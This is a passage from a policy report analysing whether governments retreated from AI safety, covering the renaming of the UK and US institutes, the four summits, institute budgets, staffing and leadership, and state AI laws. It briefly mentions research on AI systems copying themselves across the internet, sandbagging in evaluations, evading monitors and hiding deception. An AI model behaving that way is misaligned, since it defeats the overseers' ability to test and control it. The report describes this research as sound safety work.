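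| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Kept |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Privacy harms | Yes | No longer a priority of its own |
| Crime beyond hacking, such as fraud | No | Added |
| Society-wide effects, such as overreliance and job losses | Only in general terms | Added as a new research programme |

The institute kept its work on loss of control, which became very specific. It had built a benchmark of 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, and planned tests for "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. It also studied whether models could evade the people and software monitoring them.

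The new programme on society-wide effects covers labour market changes, which partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's question about jobs but leaves its question about bias unanswered. Britain changed the label, dropped one subject it had tested and added others, but kept most of the mandate. The founding document had already stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

An earlier British renaming shows why an observer has to look at which tasks a body loses. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that when the Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it lost the jobs of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed in the department. The body's remit shrank, but it kept all its safety work and had fewer other duties.

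### Four summits

Unlike a mandate, a summit declaration needs the agreement of dozens of governments, so vague wording is normal. The most informative thing to look for is a task with a deadline or a named body responsible for it.

| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Safety task with a date or responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No country that attended | A scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with UK AISI as secretariat |
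| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in the ministers' statement; 16 companies, in separate commitments | China | Companies to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The US and the UK | No new one |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, the UK and China | No leading AI power | None; the new projects were voluntary |

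The Seoul summit did not have "safety" in its official title, yet it produced the only commitment in the table with a clear deadline for named companies. Anyone tracking titles would have dated the decline one summit too early. The Paris statement praised the earlier summits for their work on safety, and the Delhi declaration called for AI to be secure and trustworthy, but neither gave anyone a new safety task with a deadline. Compared with Seoul, this is a real reduction in what governments asked for.

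The number of signatories doesn't show whether governments retreated, because it rose as the texts required less. Refusals to sign are also hard to interpret. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) treats Britain's refusal in Paris as a prominent sign that it had turned away from safety and towards American priorities. But according to The Independent, the British government's stated objection was that the Paris text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national safety. If that was the real reason, Britain refused because the text was too weak. It may also have been a convenient reason for a government that wanted to stay close to Washington. The American refusal is easier to interpret, since Vance used the same summit to warn against excessive regulation. A year later the US signed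 the Delhi declaration, which contained little to object to.

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has continued despite the change in mood. They first called it a "State of the Science" report, but it became the *International AI Safety Report*, adding "safety" to its name just as other projects were dropping the word. Kyle cited the 2025 edition in both documents defending UK AISI's new name.

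The network of government institutes moved the other way. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and no longer suggests that members must be institutes. According to Opinio Juris, the network's original mission was to advance the science of AI safety by sharing resources and running joint evaluations. NIST's list of publications shows that it still publishes joint work on how to measure AI systems, but "measurement" could equally cover how well a model writes code. The network could therefore move away from work on dangerous capabilities and still fit its new name, though the name change doesn't prove that it has.

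### Do the new words prove a retreat?

Two papers from 2026 support a pessimistic reading. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu put the renaming of both institutes and the sequence of summit titles under the heading "The Verification Retreat". They describe their wider argument as a qualitative claim about a trajectory, not a proven trend.

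The evidence supports only a weaker conclusion. The retreat they describe is mainly in institutions' remits and public emphasis, and they themselves report that UK AISI and other evaluators have gained more access to models before release.

The British case also fits their argument badly. They are concerned with hidden objectives and with loss of control, a subject UK AISI kept. They regard ordinary behavioural testing as sufficient for measuring bias, the subject it dropped. They want evaluators to look inside models with tools such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. According to its research agenda, the renamed institute was already investigating such probes as a way to detect deception.

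Their inference works better for the US centre, whose mandate leaves out loss of control, and for the summits, which stopped setting safety deadlines.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six arrangements for governing AI, including UK AISI and companies' voluntary commitments, on a scale from "strong" to "failing". Its questions include whether an outside body can halt a system and whether the people affected can challenge decisions, which are more useful questions than what an institute is called. But the ratings cover arrangements operating in 2026 and have no earlier set to compare with, so they can reveal weaknesses but can't show that anything has become weaker. The author, Tony Rost, was also the only rater, and he presents the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. To find a retreat, several people would have to apply the same questions to the institutions of 2024,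 preferably without knowing which year they were rating.

### How words can change the work

A renaming that changes nothing at first could still weaken safety governance later, because officials use mandates to set priorities. UK AISI now gives preference to risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security. Unequal career advice would be unlikely to qualify, no matter how many teenagers receive it. In Washington the important word is "demonstrable". When Lutnick published it in June 2025, an official could have used it to reject work on loss of control, because most of the evidence was still theoretical or came from laboratory tests. The same word makes that work easier to justify after the incidents that Anthropic and other companies disclosed in 2026.

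Names may affect recruitment too. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the renamed UK AI Security Institute advertised for people to study criminal misuse. A specialist in algorithmic discrimination plausibly had less reason to apply than before, but job advertisements cannot show who decided against applying, and changes in staff can have many other causes.

New language can also make safety work easier to defend politically. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* calls for research on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The research would look for ways to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them. Researchers had been asking how to do this for years under the heading of AI safety, so a minister who wants a security institute can fund one without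 changing the research.

New wording can also give officials political cover to drop work, not just to continue it. A future director could cite Kyle's ministerial statement as a reason to neglect bias testing, and would have to go against it to resume the tests. Likewise, the American instruction to resist burdensome foreign regulation gives officials a reason to avoid joint rules, even if they continue to run joint tests.

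It is difficult to prove that the change in wording caused any of this. Kyle announced the new name and the criminal misuse team together, and both followed from the same decision about priorities. The best evidence would be work that changed some time after the wording did, with no new budget, order or minister to explain it.

### When the tone improves

Trump's speeches in autumn 2026 allow a rough test of whether hostile rhetoric is evidence of a retreat and friendlier rhetoric evidence of an advance. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The White House lunch on AI risks and the companies' safety accord followed two weeks later. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. By early November, Reuters reported, he did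 not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the US far behind China.

The sequence of events suggests that tone is a poor guide to policy. The May testing agreements and the June order on early government access moved policy towards more testing while Trump's language was still dismissive, and both came before he called the danger a hoax. After his language softened, no binding duty followed in the next two months. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

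The new Force could still turn the warmer words into something observers can measure. It is meant to put the September accord into practice, and its head, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would be an advance if it had written standards, inspectors and the power to punish members that broke the rules.

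## Budgets of the safety bodies

Governments can publish a mandate for almost nothing, but they have to pay for evaluators and computing power every year. Budgets are therefore better evidence than task lists of whether a government means the work to continue. But budgets are easy to misread. Published figures for the US centre differ by a factor of more than five, mostly because people are quoting different things.

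### How to read a public budget

Public money passes through four stages. In the US, the president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress then passes an appropriation, the law that permits the spending, which sometimes sets only a maximum ("up to $10 million"). The agency allocates the money among its offices and then spends it. Britain has similar stages under other names. In a Spending Review, the Treasury agrees a budget with each department for several years. Parliament approves each year's budget in a Main Estimate and revises it in a Supplementary Estimate. After the year ends, the department reports its actual spending, or outturn.

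Actual spending can differ greatly from the budget. DSIT, the British science and technology department that houses UK AISI, spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office (2025). That amount would fund the institute for more than ten years at its recent level.

Before comparing two figures, an observer also needs to know how long the money lasts, where it came from and how much inflation will reduce its value. Suppose a minister announces £30 million for a testing institute. If the sum covers three years, it is £10 million a year. If the minister took £4 million a year of that from a university programme on AI safety, only £6 million a year is new to the field. If prices rise 3 per cent a year, the third year's £10 million buys about 6 per cent less than the first year's. If the government does not renew the funding, the institute loses £10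 million in the fourth year without anyone announcing a cut.

### Britain's figures, 2023 to 2026

The £100 million that Sunak's government announced for the taskforce in 2023 was a lump sum to start it up, so it is a poor baseline for annual budgets. A better one is in the institute's founding document, where the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024-25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Checking that promise requires the 2024-25 figure, which DSIT's later tables give as zero.

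The zero is an accounting oddity. DSIT (2026) said in the memorandum on its Supplementary Estimate that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26", so it had no earlier research spending to record. But the institute had been running since November 2023, and DSIT itself had described the 2025-26 allocation as "continued investment". Presumably the earlier money was recorded under another heading. Anyone who plotted the table without reading its notes would see what looked like a new body, created two months after UK AISI dropped "safety" from its name.

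| Period | Amount for UK AISI | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100m | Lump sum announced for the taskforce |
| 2024-25 | £0 | Result of how DSIT classified the institute |
| 2025-26 | £66m | Original allocation |
| 2025-26 | £69m | Final budget, after an increase during the year |
| 2026-27 | £60m | Budget at the start of the year |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £60m a year | Plan published in October 2025 |
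| October 2026 | £120m extra | Announcement, with no period attached |

The fall to £60 million got little attention because the government had presented the money as a four-year total. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million would go to the institute, out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. That is £60 million a year, but the total looks like a large increase over the earlier £66 million. The £240 million appeared again in DSIT's research plans that October and in its annual report the following July, so a reader adding up announcements could count it three times.

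In the October plans, DSIT (2025) described the £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations". In the 2026-27 Main Estimate, DSIT recorded it as a cut of £9 million, or 13 per cent, from the previous year's final budget, "in line with the Spending Review settlement". The cut is 9 per cent when compared with the original allocation of £66 million. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will be worth about £54 million in 2025-26 money, which is 18 per cent less than the original allocation.

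So until autumn 2026 Britain was planning a modest cut in funding, which an observer could have found only in the tables. In June 2026, two months after the new budget took effect, the AI Security Institute's website still listed "£66m in funding per financial year".

It is harder to establish whether the institute spent its £69 million in 2025-26. The annual report and accounts from DSIT (2026) include a chart of actual spending by body, with entries as small as £10 million for a shared services company, but the institute is a directorate inside the department and has no entry. The same chart shows that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky science, spent £152 million. Its final research budget that year was £184 million. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but the gap is too large to assume that the institute spent its full budget.

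### How much is the additional £120 million?

On 24 October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, announced "an additional £120 million investment" in UK AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the purpose of the money but not the number of years it covers, although it lists research on how AI will change jobs at £10 million "per year". *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the sum appeared again in the Budget four days later, but this was the same £120 million that the Treasury had already announced.

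The annual budget depends heavily on the missing number. The table below assumes the money is added to the existing £60 million a year.

| If the £120m covers | Extra each year | Total each year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120m | £180m |
| Three years | £40m | £100m |
| Five years | £24m | £84m |

Three years seems the most natural guess, since DSIT's published plan has three full financial years left to run after 2026-27. Even if that guess is wrong, the annual total would not fall below the £69 million of 2025-26 unless the government spread the money over more than 13 years. So in cash terms the October announcement more than reverses the planned cut, if the government delivers the money and doesn't lower the £60 million to make room for it. The size of the increase will be clear only when DSIT publishes its next Estimates, which might also show whether the Treasury supplied new money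 or DSIT took it from other programmes.

### Safety money or security money?

The Budget's headline total combines several kinds of spending. Koopman puts the package at more than £700 million "for AI safety and British tech firms", including an extra £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. About a sixth of the total goes to UK AISI.

The parts concerned with risk come to £455 million:

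| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m |
| UK AISI | £120m |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities in infrastructure | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m |

Biosecurity and cyber defence take almost two-thirds of this, so most of the new money is for security in the ordinary sense. Some of it, such as the biosecurity money for medical countermeasures against dangerous pathogens, would be worth spending even if AI stopped improving. The £200 million in model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new biosecurity laboratory is not public money, so it doesn't belong in the total.

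A count of spending labelled "safety" would miss the National Agentic Security Unit, whose job is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. In 2023 people would have called this work AI safety, and probably classed it under loss of control, the subject that sceptics of the renamings worried governments would drop.

UK AISI's own £120 million is harder to classify. HM Treasury listed it under "AI Security", and two weeks earlier the institute had joined the National Cyber Security Centre in issuing the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But the Treasury describes the money as covering tests of new systems, research on their capabilities and risks, and technical standards, and doesn't restrict any of these to security. The institute's listed research areas include alignment, meaning whether AI systems behave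 as people intend, and the resilience of society as AI spreads. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government's spokesperson described alignment as something "we are supporting in particular".

The new money most likely supports the 2025 mandate, which kept most of the safety research and left out bias. But the announcement is vague enough that the institute could spend all the money on tests of hacking ability. We would need a breakdown by research area to know, and the budget tables have only a single line for the institute.

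### Why the US centre has so many budgets

Three published figures for the US centre's funding measure different things. In November 2026 an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to have more money, had earlier put the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Some reports give a figure of $55 million.

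| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | The most NIST may spend on the centre from that year's regular money |
| $15m | The appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | What the centre had to work with in fiscal 2026 |
| $27m | White House request for fiscal 2027 | What the administration asked Congress to provide |
| $55m | Congress's funding for AI at NIST | Money for AI across the whole agency |
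| $84m | IFP's estimate | The cost of doing everything the administration has asked of the centre |

The $15 million is the $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for improvements to government technology. IFP spread the loan evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The American fiscal year ends on 30 September, so on that schedule the loan had run out five weeks before the Associated Press published its figure. IFP was right about fiscal 2026, and the lower figure was right by November. The $55 million figure is wrong for the centre, which is one of several parts of NIST that work on AI.

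These figures also help to distinguish the renaming from changes in funding. Congress had set the same $10 million ceiling for the AI Safety Institute in the March 2024 spending act, so regular funding stayed flat through two name changes and lost some value to inflation. The loan predates the 2025 renaming, as IFP points out, and the government had granted it for a narrower purpose, so it isn't evidence that the Trump administration invested in the renamed centre. If nothing replaces it, the centre's resources will fall by a third, from $15 million to $10 million, although nobody has voted to cut them. Political scientists would call that dismantling by default, provided Congress had a clear chance to act.

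The administration requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and tracking of AI progress. This would raise the centre's funding by 80 per cent from $15 million the year before. The request is evidence against the view that the White House wanted to underfund the centre, but it is only the first stage of the budget process. In November, more than a month into the fiscal year, the centre was still on $10 million a year.

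In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting about $325 million from the budget of NIST as a whole, but Congress rejected the cut in the spending act it passed the following January. Even a cut of that size would have been weak evidence about the centre, because NIST's managers have a lot of freedom over how to spend its money. IFP estimates that they can reallocate roughly 70 per cent of the $1.1 billion that pays for the core work of NIST's laboratories. Two per cent of the flexible part would be about $15 million, enough to more than double the centre's regular budget. Managers could also spend less than the ceiling on the centre while the agency's total went up.

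### Comparing Britain, the US and the EU

According to ABC News, the US centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million in October into $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate Britain's budget is the following multiple of the American one:

| UK AISI's annual budget | Against $10m | Against $15m |
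|---|---|---|
| £60m, in 2026-27 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| £69m, in 2025-26 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| £100m, if the new money covers three years | 13.4 | 8.9 |

"One-eighth" is therefore correct for the budgets in force at the start of November 2026. About one-sixth is fairer for the year before, since the American figure for that year should include the loan. After the October announcement, the gap will probably widen again unless Congress grants the request.

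IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That figure depends heavily on what counts as the budget. If it means all public spending, about £1.3 trillion in Britain and $7 trillion at the federal level in the US, then UK AISI's £66 million corresponds to roughly $350 million. That is still 35 times the centre's appropriation, so IFP's point holds.

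The EU AI Office doesn't fit into the comparison because it is part of the Commission, and its staff and running costs are included in the Commission's much larger totals. Its spending on legal enforcement is also hard to compare with British spending on research.

Even the Anglo-American ratio leaves out important resources. The AI Security Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities separately from its £66 million. It would otherwise have to pay for much of that computing power on the open market. The US centre can share some work with other agencies, particularly on nuclear, chemical and biological risks, and their contributions won't appear in its budget either.

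### How much would be enough?

The US centre's funding is far below estimates of what it needs. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, but did not give so large a figure.

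To reach its own estimate of $84 million, IFP listed the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan and in Lutnick's announcement, worked out how many people each would take, and priced technical staff at about $350,000 a year including overheads. Developing evaluations and standards came to $24.6 million, and running evaluations and monitoring the field to another $13.7 million. The rest covered the remaining tasks, support staff, contracts and computing. A minimal centre that did basic evaluations and skipped many secondary tasks would cost $26 million, close to what the White House requested.

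Computing is probably the weakest part of the estimate. IFP set it at 8 per cent of staff costs and overheads, or less than $6 million of the $84 million. The computing needed to test a model that can work unsupervised for days may cost far more, because evaluators have to run many long attempts and try different tools to find out what the model can do. In that case, $84 million is too low. But some of the listed tasks, such as shaping international standards in America's favour, have little to do with safety, and a centre that only tested dangerous capabilities could manage with less.

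The same problem affects the British increase. If the £120 million covers three years, UK AISI's budget rises by two-thirds, from £60 million to £100 million a year. But if the cost of a thorough test doubles over the same period, £100 million will buy only what £50 million buys now, which is a sixth less testing than the current budget buys. Neither government has published the cost of testing one model, so nobody outside government can do this calculation with real numbers.

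Budgets are also slow to reflect new models. The White House prepared its $27 million request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was one reason for the rush of government activity in spring 2026. As IFP notes, the administration's next chance to respond is its request for fiscal 2028, which does not begin until October 2027.

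## Staff, leadership and independence

Governments usually revise budgets once a year, but staff can leave at any time, so departures are often an earlier sign of retreat than budget cuts. Suppose a testing institute has funding for 40 evaluators and ten of them resign in January. If replacing them takes six months and training the new hires takes three more, the institute loses 90 of the year's 480 evaluator-months, almost a fifth of its capacity, with no change in its budget. The loss is worse if the ten include everyone who knew how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

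In June 2026, NIST presented its advisers with a plan to more than double the US centre's budget (NIST, 2026). But in July the centre's director resigned, the third to leave in less than 18 months.

### The cuts of early 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left on 5 February 2025 after a year. During that year the centre reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Two weeks after she left, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its programme supporting American chipmaking.

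That would have been about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The administration was targeting people on probation, which typically lasts a year in American agencies. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the centre was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Some writers treated the firings as if they had already happened. Axios called the institute "gutted", Meyer thought it was "effectively done for", and Lawfare referred to "soon-to-be former NIST staff".

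On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about 15 per cent of the number reported earlier. Axios (2025) found that 42 of them worked in the chip offices and that none were technical staff. At most 31 came from the rest of NIST, including the centre, so this round seems to have spared the centre's evaluators.

The centre may still have lost people that spring who don't appear in a count of dismissals, because employees who expect to be fired often find another job first. ABC News mentions departures from the centre but doesn't give a number or dates. Mistaken cuts are also hard to undo. Axios noted that the government had asked some dismissed workers to come back, but that science and technology staff could easily find private-sector jobs.

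### How many people work at the US centre?

The centre doesn't seem to have published a headcount, so it is hard to judge how much any departure weakened it. In March, NIST (2026) presented slides to an advisory committee that covered the centre's tests and partnerships in detail but left out the number of staff.

By a rough estimate, the $15 million the centre had in fiscal 2026 would pay for 33 people, and its regular $10 million would pay for 22. The estimate starts with IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee. It adds IFP's allowances of 10 per cent for other overheads and then 18 per cent of the new total for contracts and computing, which brings the figure to about $454,000 per person.

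*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article in Transformer, says that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Since UK AISI reports "100+" technical staff, the ratio also suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. This estimate is only approximate because the British figure is a minimum and excludes policy and operations staff.

More people could be doing the centre's work than its budget suggests. Other agencies can lend it staff without charge, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers as well as job applicants. The centre also leads a task force on national security risks, with experts from bodies such as the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency.

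A single specialist matters a lot in such a small team. NIST's 2024 leadership announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, lists Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. According to Transformer, he still held the post in summer 2026. His staying is good evidence of technical continuity, even though the centre had by then lost its first director and had a new chief of staff.

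Hiring more people like Christiano is difficult on government pay. The top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington was about $195,200 in 2025, and IFP thinks the centre would need to use special pay rules to attract senior researchers. NIST evidently saw a problem too, since it ended its March presentation by asking the committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

### The search for a director

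After Kelly left, the centre seems to have had no permanent director for 14 months. That would be about twice the 210 days that Axios (2025) gives as the legal limit for an acting director of NIST itself. The limit didn't apply to the centre because its director, unlike NIST's, doesn't need Senate confirmation.

The evaluators kept working in the meantime. By March 2026 they had built a system that automatically searches for attacks on AI agents.

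In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reversed the decision within days. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that Burns was in the post for four days before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only just realised where he used to work. But *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

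The two versions differ on whether Burns took office, and so on whether the centre has lost two directors or three. In both, the department chose a researcher with experience at two frontier companies and then dropped him. The political explanation is plausible, since the Pentagon was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its technology.

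Chris Fall, who took the job instead, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", and the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, when ABC News published the Associated Press story, the department still hadn't announced one. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks before Fall resigned, was doing both jobs.

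The centre had lacked a permanent director for about 18 of the 21 months since Kelly left if Fall counts as one, and for almost the whole period if the department is right that Fall was always a stopgap. Either way, this is a clear decline from 2024.

Filling the post would not have been enough to give the centre influence. Fall was in charge when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, he was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it.

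### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

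The following month, an Associated Press story described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story did not name the office or the person who made the request.

Critics worry that the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would be in charge of such work. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

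The optimistic argument deserves some weight because distance from the White House had not helped the centre. Its evaluators could reach their own conclusions about Mythos, but the people making the decision could ignore them. An evaluator who reports to Kratsios at least has a chance of being present when decisions are made.

Access to the president's advisers doesn't protect an unwelcome finding, though. The centre has never been strictly independent, since the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, appointed its leaders in 2024 too. But a scientific agency did stand between its evaluators and the White House. An informal reporting line bypasses that agency without changing the organisation chart. Political scientists would call this arena shifting if it weakened the testing.

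The White House probably can't take over the testing itself. The House Science Committee (2026) estimates that Kratsios's office has 33 full-time posts, up from 24 the year before, which makes it about as small as the centre. The greater risk is that political staff will decide who sees the results. Neither news report describes anyone altering a finding. But the administration had already stopped the centre in June from publishing its model assessments, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone did.

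If the new arrangement mainly gives the centre influence, the centre should get more money and its findings should start to affect decisions about models. If it mainly gives the White House political control over the centre, the White House will keep unfavourable results about friendly companies private, or remove staff who report them. A written rule that only the evaluators may change a technical finding would ease much of the concern, whichever office they work in.

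### Britain's stable leadership

UK AISI also lacks a permanent director. Transformer reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. The institute, then part of DSIT, still called him interim director in June 2026. Someone who tracked only vacancies would conclude that the British and American bodies had a similar problem.

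The rest of the British leadership looks much more stable. Ian Hogarth, who took over the taskforce in 2023, was still chair after it had been renamed twice. The institute also had a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director, so Beaumont was not running it alone. The acting director in Washington was also responsible for all of NIST.

Britain's figure of more than 100 technical staff shows that it has a larger team, but not whether the team is growing. The institute could shrink from 130 technical staff to 110 without having to change the figure on its website. The same web page listed an outdated budget, so the staff figure may also be out of date.

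British officials have also brought the institute close to the head of government. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer counts this kind of link among the institute's strengths. That makes it hard to argue that closeness to political leaders is harmful in itself. The American arrangement is more worrying because it came after the administration had dropped a director, apparently over a former employer, and stopped the centre's reports.

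The two governments have also treated experience at AI companies differently. Leung came from OpenAI, and the institute advertises the industry backgrounds of its other leaders, while in Washington Burns seems to have lost the job because of a similar background. Concern about such ties is reasonable, because people who test a former employer's models may go easy on it or hope to return. But an institute that refused to hire anyone from the leading companies would struggle to find people who understand their models. An institute could instead bar evaluators from testing the models of companies they recently worked for.

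### What each measure misses

| Measure | US centre | UK AISI | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Roughly 22 to 33, estimated from its budget | More than 100 technical staff | Borrowed experts, and the skills of those who left |
| Vacancy length | About 18 of the 21 months to November 2026 without a permanent director | Interim director since September 2025 | Whether the acting head has the time and authority to lead |
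| Turnover | Two or three directors lost in under 18 months | Same chair since 2023 | Why people left, and whether specialists stayed |
| Share of technical staff | Unknown | Probably 86 to 91 per cent | Changes in the total number of staff |
| Reporting line | NIST on paper, the White House informally | DSIT | Who can delay or change a finding |

The British share of technical staff comes from IFP's estimate that organisations like UK AISI have six to ten technical employees for each support worker. A higher share is not always better. Suppose an institute with 30 evaluators and ten support staff loses six evaluators and eight support staff. Its technical share rises from 75 to 92 per cent, but it has a fifth fewer evaluators, who now have to do their own paperwork.

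A total headcount can mislead when a body has several jobs. The EU AI Office has a unit for AI safety, but other parts of the office promote the development and use of AI, so the office could meet an overall hiring target while the safety unit remained short of staff. To judge the office's ability to supervise frontier models, an observer would need to know how many posts in the safety unit are filled and how many people there have technical training, and compare these numbers with a target set for that unit by a specific date.

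### How far to trust anonymous sources and job pages

Much of what outsiders know about the US centre's staff comes from anonymous sources. Such reports can mislead without anyone lying, as the story of the 497 jobs shows. The number may have come from a real plan that officials later scaled back, or from a list of everyone on probation. Either way, it described possible job losses, and readers could easily take it for a count of people who had lost their jobs.

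Several articles may also depend on the same source. MeriTalk took its account of Burns from The Washington Post and its news of Fall's resignation from Axios, so it adds no independent confirmation of either. The evidence for the centre's shift towards the White House is better. The Information spoke to serving officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, while the Associated Press relied on two former officials who wanted to protect current staff. These officials had different reasons to talk but described a shift in the same direction. Their explanations for the shift deserve less trust than their agreement that it happened, because a White House official has an obvious reason to call it better coordination.

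On-the-record statements are not always more reliable. The Commerce Department said it expected to name a new director within weeks, but nearly four months later it had not done so.

Job pages are weak evidence of staff numbers. NIST's recruitment page shows that the centre wanted more experts, but not how many applied, accepted an offer or stayed. An advertised post may be new or may replace someone who has just left. Comparing the names on leadership pages and technical reports from two dates is more informative, and is how an outsider can tell that Christiano stayed. Such comparisons have become harder for outsiders to make of the US centre since June 2026, because it publishes fewer reports.

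## Binding legal duties

Unlike testing agreements, binding duties carry penalties. Statutes specify those penalties and when they take effect, so a retreat in law should be easier to document than a loss of staff or influence. People still misidentify retreats, most often by treating a failed bill as a repealed law.

### Keeping a ledger of duties

An observer can avoid this mistake by recording each duty separately, rather than each law as a whole, because a single amendment can postpone one duty and add another. For each duty, the observer records who must do what, from what date and under what penalty, and whether lawmakers added, delayed, narrowed or repealed the duty, or never enacted it.

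When a government repeals a duty in force, companies no longer have to comply with it. A failed proposal leaves the law unchanged. Duties that a legislature has enacted but that do not apply yet fall between these two cases. Delaying one removes no protection that people already have, but it breaks a commitment to introduce the duty by a set date.

These are the main American lines as of December 2026:

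| Duty | Who | Start | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report training plans and safety tests to the federal government (2023 order) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations | January 2024 | $10,000 fine or a year in prison | Repealed, January 2025 |
| Make those reports every quarter (proposed federal rule) | The same developers | None | The same | Never enacted |
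| Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, with outside audits (California's SB 1047) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100m to train | None | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Never enacted |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents (California's SB 53) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500m | January 2026 | $1m per violation | Added |
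| Similar duties (New York's RAISE Act) | Mainly the same companies | January 2027 | $1m, then $3m | Added, then narrowed |
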